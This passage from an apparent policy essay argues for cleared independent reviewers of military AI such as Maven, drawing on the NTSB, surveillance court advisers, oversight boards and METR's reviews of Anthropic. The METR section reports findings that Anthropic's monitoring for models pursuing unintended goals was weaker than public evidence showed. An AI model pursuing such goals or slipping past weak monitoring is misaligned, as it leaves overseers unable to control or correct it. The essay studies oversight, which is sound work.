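In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on AI developers for money, so they would be good judges of a developer's claims about its model. But the Pentagon sponsors these centers, so they would be much less independent in judging how well the Pentagon's own software works.

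### An accident board for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civilian plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and publishes it with recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or change rules. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses somewhat more willing to talk. The law also bars it from releasing cockpit recordings but lets it publish the relevant parts of a transcript. A military AI board could treat operator logs similarly.

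The NTSB sometimes investigates the military too. In January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. The board tested three similar Army helicopters and disclosed that their altimeters could read 80 to 130 feet too low. The Pentagon withholds this kind of figure about Maven, although a helicopter's altimeter error near an American airport is less useful to an enemy than a detector's error rate in snow.

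After a serious crash, the Air Force usually runs a confidential safety inquiry, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a separate inquiry whose report the public can read. Military officers run both, so an AI board that copied this arrangement would not be independent of the military.

A board would also need a rule for which accidents to investigate, and the criteria that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose for stricter oversight would work fairly well. They cover systems that depend on modern AI and contribute to decisions about lethal force, including by giving advice, "with or without human oversight". Maven would qualify, although it falls outside the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons.

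An accident board would miss a detector that fails without causing a known disaster. A standing panel of cleared experts reporting to Congress could look for such failures before a strike goes wrong. Nobody appears to have introduced a bill for one. The closest proposal is Deeks's joint congressional committee on AI. In Just Security, she also calls for the executive branch to create an interagency process for reviewing high-risk AI tools, like those past presidents set up for targeted killings. That process could start sooner because it needs no new law, but every reviewer would work for the president.

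The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission would be a useful precedent for a standing panel. Congressional leaders have appointed all 12 of its members since 2000, and it reports to Congress every year. A similar panel on military AI would also need a right to records, because the Pentagon could otherwise give it only briefings.

The newest bill, which Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, relies on reports from companies instead. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and serious flaws or "concerning" model behavior within seven days. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These reports would help the Pentagon,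 but the Pentagon is the system's user rather than an outside evaluator. A company that can't see how its model behaves on a classified network would also have little to report.

Congress could require an unclassified summary of any of these reviews. The law would have to say what a summary must contain, or officials could comply with a vague one. Congress created a similar requirement in 2015 for the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance. The government must review the court's significant opinions for release, and if it withholds one entirely on security grounds, it must publish a summary of how the court interpreted the law.

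### How similar bodies have fared

Four American bodies have given outsiders access to secret or sensitive material.

| Body | What members can see | Who appoints them | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, created 1988 | Nuclear weapons plants and their records | The president, with Senate approval | Vacancies left it without a quorum |
| Surveillance court advisers, created 2015 | Whatever the judges consider relevant to a case | The judges | They kept their role |
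| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, independent since 2007 | Secret counterterrorism programs | The president, with Senate approval | President Trump fired three members, leaving one |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, created 2022 | What companies and agencies agreed to share | Homeland security officials | The department dismissed every member |

The nuclear safety board is the best model for military AI because it oversees a department that makes weapons and wants to keep its operations running. The board employs engineers, stations inspectors at several sites and publishes many of their reports. When it makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject it. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to some facilities and documents. Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right to information.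 The board would probably have lost the dispute if its access had depended on an agreement with the department.

Judges on the surveillance court can appoint advisers, who are lawyers and technical experts with clearances, to argue against the government or explain technology. In 2018 the advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages did too little to protect Americans. A judge largely agreed, an appeals court upheld much of his ruling, and the government published redacted opinions in October 2019. The FBI had to start recording why its agents searched for an American's messages. But the advisers are limited because judges decide when to call them and what they see. There is also no obvious equivalent for a bombing campaign, since no court reviews Maven's targets.

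The privacy board showed that a cleared body can publish a damaging conclusion about a secret program. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case where the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the program the next year. The board could not simply investigate Minab, because its remit covers counterterrorism, not wars between countries. One of the members Trump fired, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist. A judge ruled that firing Felten and a colleague was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

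The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the NTSB. It had no subpoena power, but in its 2024 report on a Chinese hack of Microsoft's email service, it bluntly called the intrusion "preventable". Microsoft corrected its inaccurate public account of the hack's cause only after the board had repeatedly questioned the company about it. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese hack of American phone companies.

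The privacy board and the cyber board lost most or all of their members within about a week of President Trump's inauguration. The surveillance court's advisers had more protection because judges appoint them. This is a good reason to let congressional leaders or judges appoint the members of an AI review body, though the executive branch would still control their clearances.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

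AI companies have recently tried something close to cleared review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has read confidential material at Anthropic and published its own judgments.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they read an internal report that included examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker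 than it appeared from the public evidence.

The public could not have learned that last point from Anthropic's own report, and METR made it without publishing the examples. A cleared reviewer could similarly tell Congress and the public that Maven appears to perform worse in its field logs than in officials' testimony, without listing any of the conditions in which it fails.

But for this review, METR worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company didn't remove anything, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

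METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. However, METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

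METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. METR also thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review of that report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

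In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. A military reviewer could easily include a similar statement in a public summary about Maven. It would help readers judge the summary and tell an enemy almost nothing.

Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees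 and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees.

The published criticism of Anthropic is decent evidence that METR has not simply approved what it was shown. The point about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic can tell METR to leave. Amodei compared the arrangement to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't have that power over their supervisors. A body that reviewed Maven at the Pentagon's invitation would face a worse version of this problem, because the Pentagon could revoke its clearances as well as take away its desks.

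### Working out whether AI contributed

Suppose an American missile hits a crowded market that the military had listed as an arms depot. A review board with full clearances has to find out whether AI contributed.

The board first has to preserve the evidence, including the exact version of each model, before a routine update replaces it. Ideally, the logs would contain what *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recommends recording for military systems: the model and version, the prompts, any rules the output triggered, what people changed, and what happened next. If nobody recorded these, the board may never get a firm answer.

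Next, the board traces the label "arms depot" to its source. Suppose a person entered it nine years earlier, and the file contains a later warning that the record was old. To find out whether the software left out the warning, the board has the same language model summarize the file 100 times, because its answers can vary. Suppose 83 of the summaries omit the warning. The board then corrects the record and runs the ranking software again. If the market drops off the list, the ranking depended on the old label.

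The board also has to look at testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that a model trained on many landscapes can still do badly if developers checked and adjusted it in only one. If the software's image detector also labeled the market stalls as trucks, the board would want to know whether anyone had tested that version on a market.

Then it measures how carefully people checked the targets. Suppose officers reviewed 900 targets, spent a median of 90 seconds on each, and rejected nine (1%). In exercises, with ten minutes per target, they had rejected 9%, which would be 81 of the 900. Rushed review may therefore have let through about 72 targets that officers would otherwise have stopped, though the exercises may have deliberately included more bad targets.

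Finally, the board asks what would have happened without the software. Suppose planners working by hand could have prepared 100 targets a day, and the market was number 640 on their old list. They would have reached it on the seventh day, three days after new satellite images were due. With AI, they struck it on the first day. In this case AI contributed to the deaths even if every part of the software worked as designed, because it let planners act on a bad record before anyone was due to correct it.

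| Question | What the board could publish | What it would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the error start? | A person mislabeled the site years ago, and nobody corrected the record | The database entry and its intelligence sources |
| What did the software do? | It ranked the site using the old label, and its summaries usually left out a warning | Prompts, model version and ranking method |
| How well did people check? | Officers typically had less than two minutes for each target | Names, units and the other targets |
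| Would the strike have happened anyway? | Probably not, because new images were due before planners would have reached the site | The satellite's schedule and the length of the list |

The board would check these statements for mosaic risks, then publish them and say how confident it is in each one. The last answer is the least certain because it depends on guesses about what planners would have done with the new images.

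### The objections

Every new person with access could leak classified information. Adding 20 reviewers would increase Maven's 50,000 or more users by only 0.04%, but the risk of harm would rise by more than that, because a reviewer might hold a complete list of the system's weaknesses while an ordinary user sees a few targets. Reviewers could reduce the risk by reading the list in a secure room and leaving every copy there.

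The executive branch could also threaten reviewers' clearances. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had said the 2020 election was secure. Krebs had led the government's cybersecurity agency and sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board. The order also suspended the clearances of people at the company where he worked, which he soon left. Reviewers would have good reason to fear that angering the administration could endanger their colleagues' clearances as well as their own.

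Congress could give reviewers fixed terms and require the president to tell the armed services committees within days why any reviewer lost clearance. That would make a reprisal politically riskier but would not prevent one, because courts have long been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. Full-time reviewers with no outside employer would be somewhat harder to pressure.

Reviewers may come to identify with the people they review. Many would also have industry ties, as the Pentagon's advisers do. The National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and airlines help it gather facts but keeps them out of its analysis. An AI board could likewise let Palantir's engineers explain the logs but exclude them from its analysis.

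Military officers will worry more about delay. Investigating a strike afterward delays the next one only by the time it takes to copy logs and interview people, but testing before use can cause real delays. Reviewers could limit them by testing only each major new version while troops keep using the old one, with an exception for emergencies. But if the old version has a dangerous fault, waiting for tests of its replacement could also lead to deaths.

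The most serious objection is that a secret review may reassure people without informing them. An official could tell Congress that cleared experts had examined Maven, and legislators might stop asking questions even if the experts had been appalled. A one-word verdict would not help much. METR's judgment that Anthropic's risk was low would have been misleading if METR had not explained that this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

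The law should therefore require reviewers to publish at least whether the system met its standard in every approved condition, the main reason for their conclusion, and whether withheld evidence was important to it. It should also let them publish, without anyone's permission, whether they received everything they asked for.
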